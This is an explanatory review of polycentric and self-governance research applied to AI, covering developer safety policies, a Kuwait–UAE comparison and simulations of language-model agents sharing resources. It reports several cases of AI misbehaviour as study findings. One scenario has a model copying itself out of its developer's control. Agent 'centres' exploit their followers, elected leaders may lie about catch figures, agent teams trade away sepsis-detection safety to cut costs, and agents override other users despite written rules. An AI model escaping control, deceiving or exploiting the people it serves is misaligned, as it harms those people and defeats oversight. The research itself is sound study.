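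Company policies adjust to one another less. *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) finds that the leading developers' policies have clear internal triggers but mostly address each company's own conduct. One exception is Anthropic's provision that it may lower its required safeguards if another developer passes a capability threshold without similar safeguards. Anthropic is taking a rival into account, as the definition of polycentricity requires, but the provision weakens its commitment.

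The descriptive claim is therefore about half right. Authority overlaps everywhere, and mutual adjustment is visible inside the EU and between some American states, but company policies and transatlantic reporting are closer to fragmentation.

### The argument for many centres

Cihon and colleagues treat centralisation as a matter of degree. World trade is highly centralised under the World Trade Organization (WTO), while environmental policy is spread over hundreds of agreements. The argument for keeping AI governance closer to the dispersed end has four premises.

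One argument for polycentric governance is that problems differ in scale, so the bodies that handle them should too. Ostrom's police studies support this, but the departments in those studies did not have to attend one another's meetings, as members of international bodies are expected to do. Poorer states and civil society groups lack the resources to follow every forum, while powerful participants can follow them all and choose where to engage. Cihon and colleagues note that leading AI firms joined an expert group at the OECD, whose members are mostly rich countries, but did not seem to give United Nations forums the same priority. Computing power and expertise are also concentrated in a few places, so formally independent governing bodies may depend on the same few suppliers.

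A second advantage is that many centres can try different rules at once. But the parties they govern can then shop for the rules they prefer. Developed countries did this with intellectual property. They resisted attempts to deal with it at the UN's trade and development conference, pushed it towards the World Intellectual Property Organization, and finally moved it to the WTO over the protests of developing countries. Forum shopping can also break a deadlock. Campaigners against landmines left a stalled UN process and obtained the Ottawa Treaty, which banned the weapons. Cihon and colleagues do not think the historical evidence is enough to tell whether forum shopping helps or harms overall. It does suggest that powerful states benefit most, since the United States led most of the successful cases.

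Experiments are useful only if the centres learn from one another, which is the third premise. This learning can be slow. From 1987 the Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, encouraged the use of hydrofluorocarbons to replace the chemicals it was phasing out. Hydrofluorocarbons are potent greenhouse gases, so the treaty was working against the aims of other environmental treaties, and governments took nearly thirty years to agree on an amendment. There is also little evidence on learning. *Empirical research on polycentric governance* (2024) reviewed the field and found that existing studies largely fail to address how these systems change over time. Without studies of change, researchers can show that a polycentric system performed well at one moment, but not that it did so because its centres had learned from one another.

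The last premise is that one centre's failure stays contained. Cihon and colleagues observe that a dispersed system would fail as completely as a single institution only if all its parts failed at once. This is a good argument about regulators, since if one American state writes a bad AI law, the others can keep theirs, but a poor one about developers, whose mistakes cross borders immediately. Unlike a bad patrol, which affects only one town, a chatbot can harm people in many countries before any regulator has learned from the first complaint. In December 2025, Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, began generating thousands of sexualised images of people without their consent. Just Security's *Grok Showed the World What Ungoverned AI Looks Like* (2026) treats this as a case study in missing international coordination.

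These objections do not justify a single world authority. Central bodies are also slow. In 1947, 19 countries took eight months to agree on tariff cuts of 26%, while the 125 parties to the talks that began in 1986 took 91 months to agree on cuts of 38%. A central body also gives lobbyists a single target, and it must choose between strict rules and wide membership. Negotiators weakened the legal obligations in the Paris climate agreement so that the United States could join without a Senate vote. The United States later left the agreement.

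A strong central body can shape behaviour well beyond its own field. Drafters of environmental treaties, for example, have avoided trade measures altogether for fear of conflict with WTO rules. Cihon and colleagues conclude that a well-designed central body covering a coherent set of issues could be better than the present arrangement, but that a badly designed one could be worse and hard to remove.

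McGinnis favours polycentric governance but lists six ways real systems fall short of the ideal. They entrench inequalities, favour small changes over large ones, become very complex, split along structural lines, fail to coordinate, and lack clear shared values. He still thinks they are worth having because people who find one route to reform blocked can try another. Trying another route takes time, which may be available when the problem is bias in recruitment software but probably isn't in a fast-moving accident.

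### Responding after prevention fails

Mengesha argues that AI developers' policies concentrate on preventing harm and neglect how several organisations would respond together if prevention failed. In one of the paper's scenarios, a model copies itself out of its developer's control but cannot improve itself, and everyone is unsure how dangerous it is. Existing policies have no explicit trigger for this situation. The developer, cloud companies and governments might first discuss it during the crisis.

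The cause is the same problem the ten players faced over paying for a guard. Preparation benefits everyone a little but costs a few organisations a lot. Uncertainty makes this worse. Mengesha cites experiments in which groups must contribute enough to avoid a shared catastrophe. When members do not know how much is enough, cooperation collapses, even among those who want to cooperate, because each expects the others to contribute less.

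Mengesha's remedy is a public registry of scenarios chosen by an independent panel. For these scenarios, developers, cloud companies, infrastructure operators and government agencies would file plans that specify what would trigger a response, what they would do and what resources they would commit. The registry would then be used to find gaps and incompatible plans. Organisations might also post bonds, which they would forfeit if they failed to act when their own trigger was met.

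The registry resembles the forensic laboratory in the police studies, a large service shared by many separate centres. Each centre would keep its existing authority but would have to tell the others its intentions. The bonds look like the weakest part, since someone would have to decide during an ambiguous emergency whether a trigger had been met. The proposal is also untested, and the registry's value would depend on the quality of the information it received. Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock* (2026) points out that private companies control most of the relevant data on AI capabilities and failures. It recommends trusted channels for sharing these data with governments, and diplomatic back-channels modelled on the "red phones" of the Cold War.

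### Slow approvals in Kuwait

Kuwait and the United Arab Emirates (UAE) are both small, oil-rich and well connected to the internet, but their governments have had very different success in using AI. In *The Future of AI in the GCC Post-NPM Landscape* (2025), Albous, Alboloushi and Lacheret used IAD to study why. They collected 62 public documents issued between 2018 and 2025, interviewed 20 people in Kuwait and 19 in the UAE, and sorted the rules they found into Ostrom's three levels.

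In Kuwait, the cabinet, parliament and two technology agencies each had a say in major projects. One official described the process as "three signatures, three calendars". A January 2023 framework agreement with Google Cloud had still not produced a licensed data centre when the study ended. In the UAE, a minister for AI could issue binding directives, agencies faced fines for missing deadlines on data connections, and pilot projects grew into working services.

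Albous and colleagues' description of Kuwait's system as more polycentric than the UAE's is doubtful. If it were right, the comparison would be evidence against polycentricity. Each of Kuwait's bodies could stop a project, but none could go ahead without the others, so they were more veto holders than independent centres. The UAE is a federation of autonomous emirates, whereas Kuwait is a unitary state, and one of the study's main success stories, Smart Dubai, was a single emirate's programme. A fairer reading is that overlapping vetoes cause delay, and that an independent centre with power to act can avoid it.

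Kuwait and Dubai also differed in their budget rules. Kuwait's accounting rules treated rented AI processors as long-term capital, and unspent capital budgets lapsed at the end of the year. Dubai's agencies could put their savings into new projects. The study compares only two countries and proposes four causes, so it cannot show how much of the delay came from dispersed authority.

It also measures the uptake of AI rather than its safety. Kuwaiti legislators were wary partly because Amnesty International had called the country's 2020 COVID-19 tracing app highly invasive, and some of the delay may have protected people. Albous and colleagues praise the UAE's system for having few centres, but they also see a weakness in its protections. They recommend an independent audit office, which would add a centre, and a right to an explanation of automated decisions.

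### AI agents that choose their own centres

One reason for having several centres is that tasks vary in size, which is why police departments do too. Mukhopadhyay, Filos-Ratsikas and Danassis (2026) give another reason in *The Delegation Dilemma*, which is that a leader with many followers need not worry much about losing one of them.

In the model, agents can work alone or join a group led by one of them, the centre. Members share a fixed cost but give up control to the centre, which can exploit them for private gain. An exploited member may leave at the next opportunity. In the simulations, the fixed cost is 1 per round, however many members share it, and giving up control lowers a member's payoff by 0.6. The centre gains 0.4 per round from each member it exploits. Members must stay for five rounds, and the game has a 99% chance of continuing after each round.

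With these numbers, a group needs at least three members for a follower to benefit from joining. An agent alone bears a cost of 1. In a group of two, the follower bears half the fixed cost plus 0.6, or 1.1, which is more than it would bear alone. In a group of three, the follower's total falls to about 0.93.

They also set a maximum group size. Exploiting one member for five rounds gains the centre about 1.96, allowing for the chance that the game ends early. When that member leaves, the centre's share of the fixed cost rises for the rest of the game, which is expected to last about 95 more rounds. In a group of seven, the share rises from 1/7 to 1/6 and the centre loses about 2.26 in total, more than it gained. In a group of eight, it loses only 1.70, so exploitation leaves it better off. If exploited members left only half the time, the largest group safe from exploitation would have five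 members instead of seven.

Thirty agents who all want to belong to a safe group therefore need five to ten centres. A single centre would cost each agent the least, but the threat of one member leaving would not restrain it.

Mukhopadhyay and colleagues then ran ten simulations, each with 30 agents controlled by the language model GPT-6 Luna. Five simulations began with one centre in charge of all the agents, and five began with every agent independent. They counted a period as polycentric if at least two groups had between three and seven members. By that measure, 117 of 200 periods were polycentric, with little difference between the two starting points.

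The label refers to the size of the groups, not to how the centres behaved. Groups kept growing past the safe limit, one of them to 14 members, then lost members and formed again. After the first period, centres exploited their members 53% of the time in the runs that began with one centre and 42% of the time in the others. In the first set, centres took more than the gain from cooperation, so their followers were worse off overall than if they had worked alone. In the second set, followers kept about 8% of the gain.

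The centre's ability to replace members explains much of the gap between the model and the simulations. The model assumes that a centre never replaces a member who leaves, but in the simulations it could recruit others, and former members often got the chance to return. When the researchers gave a larger language model, GPT-6 Sol, 1,988 of the decisions that Luna had faced, it began new exploitation in 42% of them, compared with 32% for Luna. In cases where only Sol chose to exploit, its explanations focused on the new members who would soon arrive, while Luna's focused on the lasting harm of losing the old ones.

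The choice of model thus affected how centres used the same powers, which is relevant to the argument that failures stay contained. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues suggest that formally separate centres may repeat one another's mistakes if they run on similar models, but their experiment does not test this.

Human followers who leave an exploitative centre can often warn the next recruit, but the agents could not. They could see who belonged to which group, but not whom a centre had exploited. A rule that made exploitation public would let recruits learn of a centre's bad reputation, and Mukhopadhyay and colleagues accept that reputation or auditing could keep larger groups honest.

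## Self-governance among AI agents that share a resource

The researchers had fixed the rules of that simulation, so the agents could not have adopted such a rule themselves. Self-governance means that the users of a resource make, monitor and enforce their own rules. The villagers in Ostrom's cases did all three, and researchers are now testing whether groups of language models can.

### Human groups in the laboratory

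Hobbes held that agreements without a sword to enforce them are only words. Ostrom, Walker and Gardner (1992), in *Covenants with and without a Sword*, tested this claim on groups of eight people. Each participant divided tokens between a market with a fixed return and a shared market, where returns fell as the group put in more. A group would earn the most with 36 tokens in the shared market, but selfish players would put in 64. The group's gain from the shared market is proportional to *X*(72 − *X*), where *X* is the group's total tokens there. This is 1,296 at 36 tokens and 512 at 64, so selfish play yields about 40% of the possible gain. Groups that could not communicate put in even more than 64.

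Communication alone helped a great deal. Participants talked face to face, then decided in private. They kept their promises in many rounds, although standard theory predicted that talking would change nothing, since the promises were not binding and participants learned only the group's total. When the total was too high, they scolded whoever was responsible without knowing who it was.

Sanctions alone did not help. Participants could pay a fee to fine someone else, which a purely selfish player would never do. Participants fined each other so often that the fees and fines exceeded what the group gained from restraint. A few fines looked like revenge.

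Groups that talked and then chose to adopt their own sanctioning system did best, earning 90% of the maximum after paying their fines. These groups had opted for sanctions, so they may have been unusually cooperative to begin with. But a related experiment in Colombian villages also suggests that it matters who makes the rules. Villagers who faced an outside limit on harvesting, with a 1 in 16 chance of inspection, took more than villagers who had no limit but could talk.

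### The fishery that most models emptied

Cooperative AI is the study of how AI systems and the people using them can benefit from working together when their interests partly conflict. Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues set out its agenda in *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020), which treats institutions as one of four foundations of cooperation, alongside understanding, communication and commitment. Institutions matter because shared rules can support the other three, for example by penalizing broken promises.

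Most of the later work on shared resources builds on GovSim, a simulation that Piatti, Jin and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Cooperate or Collapse*. Five agents fish a lake that holds up to 100 tons. Each month they privately choose their catches, see what everyone took, and talk. The remaining fish then double, up to the 100-ton limit. If fewer than 5 tons are left, the fishery collapses permanently.

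The five agents can each take 10 tons a month indefinitely. If each takes 12, the stock falls to 80 tons after the first month and 40 after the second, and they empty the lake in the third. Each agent catches 120 tons if all five keep to 10 tons a month for the full 12 months, but only 20 if they empty the lake in the first month.

Piatti and colleagues ran each model 15 times, across the fishery and two equivalent scenarios about grazing and pollution. Eight of the 13 models in their main results never sustained the resource for the full year. The best, GPT-4o, did so in eight of its 15 runs. *[Re] Cooperate or Collapse*, a replication, largely reproduced these results.

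Piatti and colleagues attribute overuse to agents' failure to think through the long-term effects of greed. When they prompted agents to consider what would happen if everyone acted the same way, groups lasted significantly longer. This supports their explanation, although the prompt also supplied some of the reasoning. Communication also reduced overuse by 21%.

GovSim publishes every agent's catch, so monitoring is effortless and perfect, whereas Ostrom's participants saw only totals. But the agents have no way to bind or punish one another. When Piatti and colleagues added a selfish newcomer to groups of four GPT-4o agents, the survival rate fell from 53% to 33%. In some runs, the other agents persuaded the newcomer to cooperate.

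Making models more capable may not be enough to solve the problem. *CoopEval* found that recent models consistently defect in one-shot dilemmas, and cites earlier work in which stronger reasoners cooperated less. Kumar and colleagues did not find that reasoning reduced cooperation among 41 open-weight models, but those models came close to the best group outcome in only 0.5% of their commons games.

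### Agents that write their own laws

*Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (Rehm, 2026) gave agents the collective-choice level that GovSim lacked. The agents could propose laws as short Python programs that capped catches, imposed penalties, moved savings or expelled a member. Software tested each law on a copy of the fishery and showed voters the results. Laws that won a majority ran automatically every round. Each agent needed 7 units of fish per round and dropped out for good if its catch and savings fell short.

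In the easiest version, the lake could supply 50 units a round and the agents needed 35. The share of runs that lasted all 12 rounds with nobody starving rose from 52.5% without laws to 75% with them. The difference is promising, but with 40 runs of each kind, it is no longer statistically significant after correction for the six comparisons Rehm made.

In the harshest version, the lake's yield shrank to 28 units and laws barely helped. One run in 40 succeeded with laws, compared with none without them. Four agents need exactly 28 units, and the agents worked out that expelling one member would bring demand down to the yield. Across all versions, bills to expel a named member were the second most common kind of proposal, but only 1.6% of them passed.

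Rehm then replayed one expulsion law to voters in two forms. Only 8% voted for it when it took effect at once and the preview showed who would be expelled, but 55% did when the expulsion came later and the preview showed no effects. The preview works as an information rule, and it may have influenced the vote more than many changes to the law itself would have. Survival in the harshest version rose to 27.5% when the group started with 100 units in a shared treasury, nearly always with all five members still present.

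*Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected Leadership* (Faulkner, Deshpande and colleagues, 2026) added a position rule that created an elected leader. Candidates with personalities ranging from altruistic to competitive wrote policies, and the other agents elected one of them each round. Only the winner saw the full catch figures, and the winner could lie about them but could not force anyone to fish less. Voters mostly chose candidates who put the group first. Elected leadership raised survival time by 128.6%, but this figure is hard to interpret without the starting point, since lasting two months instead of one is already a 100% increase.

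In *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation* (Gupta, Zhong and colleagues, 2025), agents had to learn from their own results and from more successful peers how their actions led to rewards. They voted on a norm written in plain language and could give up some of their own rewards to punish others. Cooperation emerged in several models, with systematic differences between them.

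*Restitution Over Deterrence* revisited the problem of the greedy outsider, who could empty a fishery within two or three rounds despite social pressure. Outcomes improved roughly three- or fourfold when the agents could vote by majority to return the offender's catch to the pool.

| Study | Rule types changed | Who enforces the rules | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Piatti and colleagues | None, but agents can talk | Nobody | Most groups exhaust the stock |
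| Rehm | Aggregation, plus any rules the agents enact | Program code | Better survival under abundance, almost none under fatal scarcity |
| Faulkner and colleagues | Position, aggregation, information | Nobody; the leader persuades | Longer survival, welfare up 55.4% |
| Gupta and colleagues | Payoff, aggregation, information | Other agents, at their own cost | Cooperation in some models more than others |
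| *Restitution Over Deterrence* | Payoff | A majority vote, with immediate effect | 2.7 to 4.3 times better with a greedy outsider |

### Silence and large numbers

AI agents that cannot communicate or change their rules mostly overuse a shared resource, as Hardin predicted. In *Draining the Energy Commons* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026), four copies of a model drew electricity from a shared, renewable reserve. Each was told to keep its own supply running, and none could talk to the others. GPT, Gemini and Grok models all preserved the reserve when demand stayed within what it could renew and overdrew it when demand was higher. When demand was 1.2 times the maximum renewal, early requests averaged 1.21 times that maximum, so the agents as a whole showed no restraint.

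Unlike Hardin's herdsmen, these agents had no selfish reason to ruin their resource. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues calculated that even selfish agents would have preserved the reserve if they had given reasonable weight to their own future supply. The agents behaved like impatient users, and a rule that showed them future shortages might have helped even without penalties.

In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied the effect of group size. They asked models to write strategies as code, some with instructions to be selfish and others to serve the group, then simulated 512 users who copied whichever approach earned more. In larger groups, selfish strategies took over and everyone ended up worse off.

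One of their games shows why, since each contribution doubles in value and is then split equally among the group. A contributor gets back half of what they put in when the group has four members, but only about 3% when it has 64. The agents saw only how many others had cooperated, so they could not single out free-riders. The simulation also had none of the boundaries, nested groups and local monitoring that human communities use to deal with large numbers of people.

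### Teams that share work

In most current uses, people set the rules for AI teams. Two studies of such teams therefore test the effects of rules more than self-governance, but they use more realistic tasks than sharing a simulated lake.

In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) asked Claude models to build software that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The software was meant to catch 95% of cases at an average cost of no more than $1,000 per patient. Meeting both targets was impossible because treatment cost $4,000 and discharge $500, so catching 27 of the 28 cases among 100 test patients would cost at least $1,445 per patient. The models had to decide how much safety to sacrifice to lower the cost.

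A team of one manager and eight coders sacrificed more safety than a single agent. With Mythos Preview, the most capable model tested, the team's software caught a share of cases 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's software did. On a second task, recommending news without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap between team and single agent, at 3 points, so a model's ability did not predict how safely its teams would behave.

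Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the gap to diffusion of responsibility. Agents in teams were less likely to test the whole system, notice harm or fix it. In the sepsis task, these three behaviours statistically accounted for 84% of the gap, though the link was weaker in the news task.

Having coders review one another's work did not reliably help, even with instructions to look for safety problems, and neither did telling every coder that they were personally responsible for safety. Naming one coder as safety lead, with authority to change any file, worked better, but not equally well across models. The most reliable remedy was to have both a safety lead and a written safety specification from the manager.

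In Ostrom's evidence, forests did best when users watched one another. Coding agents have less reason to do this, because an agent loses nothing if a colleague's module misses a patient, whereas a farmer who ignores a neighbour's theft of water loses some of his own. Each agent would leave safety to the others, as with the guard in the ten-player game, so it helps to make it one agent's job.

*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared teams of agents, each acting for one user, with a single coordinator acting for everyone. The coordinator usually did better. When researchers' agents shared a limited computing budget, teams of Claude Opus 5 agents achieved 30% of the best possible value, against 64% for the coordinator. Many agents never acted. With Claude Sonnet 5, the share of agents that acted fell from 66% in teams of four to 10% in teams of 16.

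The remedy depended on the setting:

- **Computing budget.** A team lead with instructions to put the most valuable jobs first took teams of four and eight past the coordinator. This is a position rule.
- **Clinic appointments.** Agents often offered urgent patients a later date or other advice when they should have moved a routine booking. Stricter instructions, which are choice rules, raised Opus 5's success from 70.5% to 95.3%, above the coordinator's 84.3%.
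- **Group orders and bookings.** Agents often paid before reading a message about what another user wanted. Putting a lead in charge of payment made almost no difference. Blocking payment until the agent had read its messages, which changes the information available when it acts, rescued 73% of Opus 5's failed runs, compared with 46% when the researchers simply ran them again.

This fits Ostrom's work, which found no specific rules that worked everywhere. A coordinator will not work everywhere either. In these tests it had no interests of its own, unlike the centres in *The Delegation Dilemma*, and users who do not trust one another may not agree on a coordinator.

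### From simulated fisheries to real institutions

In Rehm's fishery, an enacted law takes effect every round whether or not any agent still supports it, so rules-in-form and rules-in-use coincide by design. The communities Ostrom studied had to keep paying guards, settling disputes and resisting the temptation to ignore violations, but these agents do not. The experiment therefore tests whether agents can agree on good rules, but reveals little about whether they would keep them.

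Agents can still break rules that exist only as text. Paliskara and colleagues gave some Claude teams written house rules against overriding other users' choices and paying too early. The teams improved, but they went on overriding one another. They could not disregard the software check on unread messages. But when a rule is written as code, voters may approve it without weighing what it will do. Showing Rehm's voters the full source code did not close the gap between the two forms of the expulsion law.

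Ostrom's work may also be in the models' training data. A lake with a known growth rate is a textbook example, and Gupta and colleagues warn that models may retrieve a strategy from their training data when a game's rewards are explicit. Cooperation learned this way would still have value, since people also learn restraint from what others tell them, but the possibility makes success in a fishery weaker evidence about resources that no textbook describes. Wording also affects agents' behavior. One sentence of framing raised their willingness to vote for their own removal from 2.5% to 91%.

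GovSim runs for 12 simulated months, while some of Ostrom's institutions lasted for centuries. The agents are often copies of one model, which creates problems that villages do not have. Identical agents that receive identical information may all make the same choice when the group needs them to spread out. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), groups of nine agents using one model completed an average of 6 out of 8 jobs. Giving each agent a different number raised this to 7.25, while giving them all the same number lowered it to 5.12. Real users also differ in power, and *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* notes that studies of self-governance usually leave this out.

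Kumar and colleagues offer some evidence that games are still informative. How models behaved in six games predicted how well teams of them, sharing a budget, analysed data and wrote scientific reports, even after controlling for general ability. But the clearest links they report come from games about matching others' effort and producing something jointly, so the study does little to validate the commons game.

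None of these groups governed themselves at the constitutional level. The researchers decided who could vote, what a law could change and when the experiment would end. A company that runs AI agents would have the same power, and could cancel their rules by editing a prompt. The company alone would decide whether to follow Ostrom's seventh principle, that outside authorities respect users' right to make rules.

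### Do the design principles carry over?

Harré (2025), in *From Firms to Computation*, proposes that they do. The argument concerns companies in which people and AI agents work together, and an agent may do well for itself while harming the whole. Harré starts from the Price equation, a formula from evolutionary biology:

change in average performance × average fitness = covariance between groups + average covariance within groups

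Fitness here means how far a team or agent expands its influence. The first covariance is positive if better-performing teams expand. The second is negative if the worst-performing agents inside each team are the ones that gain influence. For example, a trading agent that hoards information might outdo its colleagues while its team falls behind. Harré treats Ostrom's principles as "alignment operators", which change the payoffs so that an agent gains by helping its team. A graduated sanction would penalize hoarding a little more each time.

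Harré explains clearly how the principles could work but offers little evidence that they do. He relies on theory, a worked example of graduated sanctions in the prisoner's dilemma, and case studies of organisations such as algorithmic trading firms. The equation doesn't provide the missing evidence, because it sorts change into components and, as Harré says, involves no assumptions about causes. It would hold equally well in a firm where the sanctions had done nothing.

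The experiments with agents are a better test, but their support for Ostrom's design principles is uneven. Participation in rule-making seems to help when there is enough of the resource for everyone. Sanctions help against a greedy outsider, though the sanction that worked was not graduated and returned the whole catch at once. Mutual monitoring had disappointing results in software teams whose members had no stake in the outcome. None of these studies isolated the effect of nested layers of governance, which matter most for large systems and had the weakest statistical support in Cox and colleagues' review of human cases.
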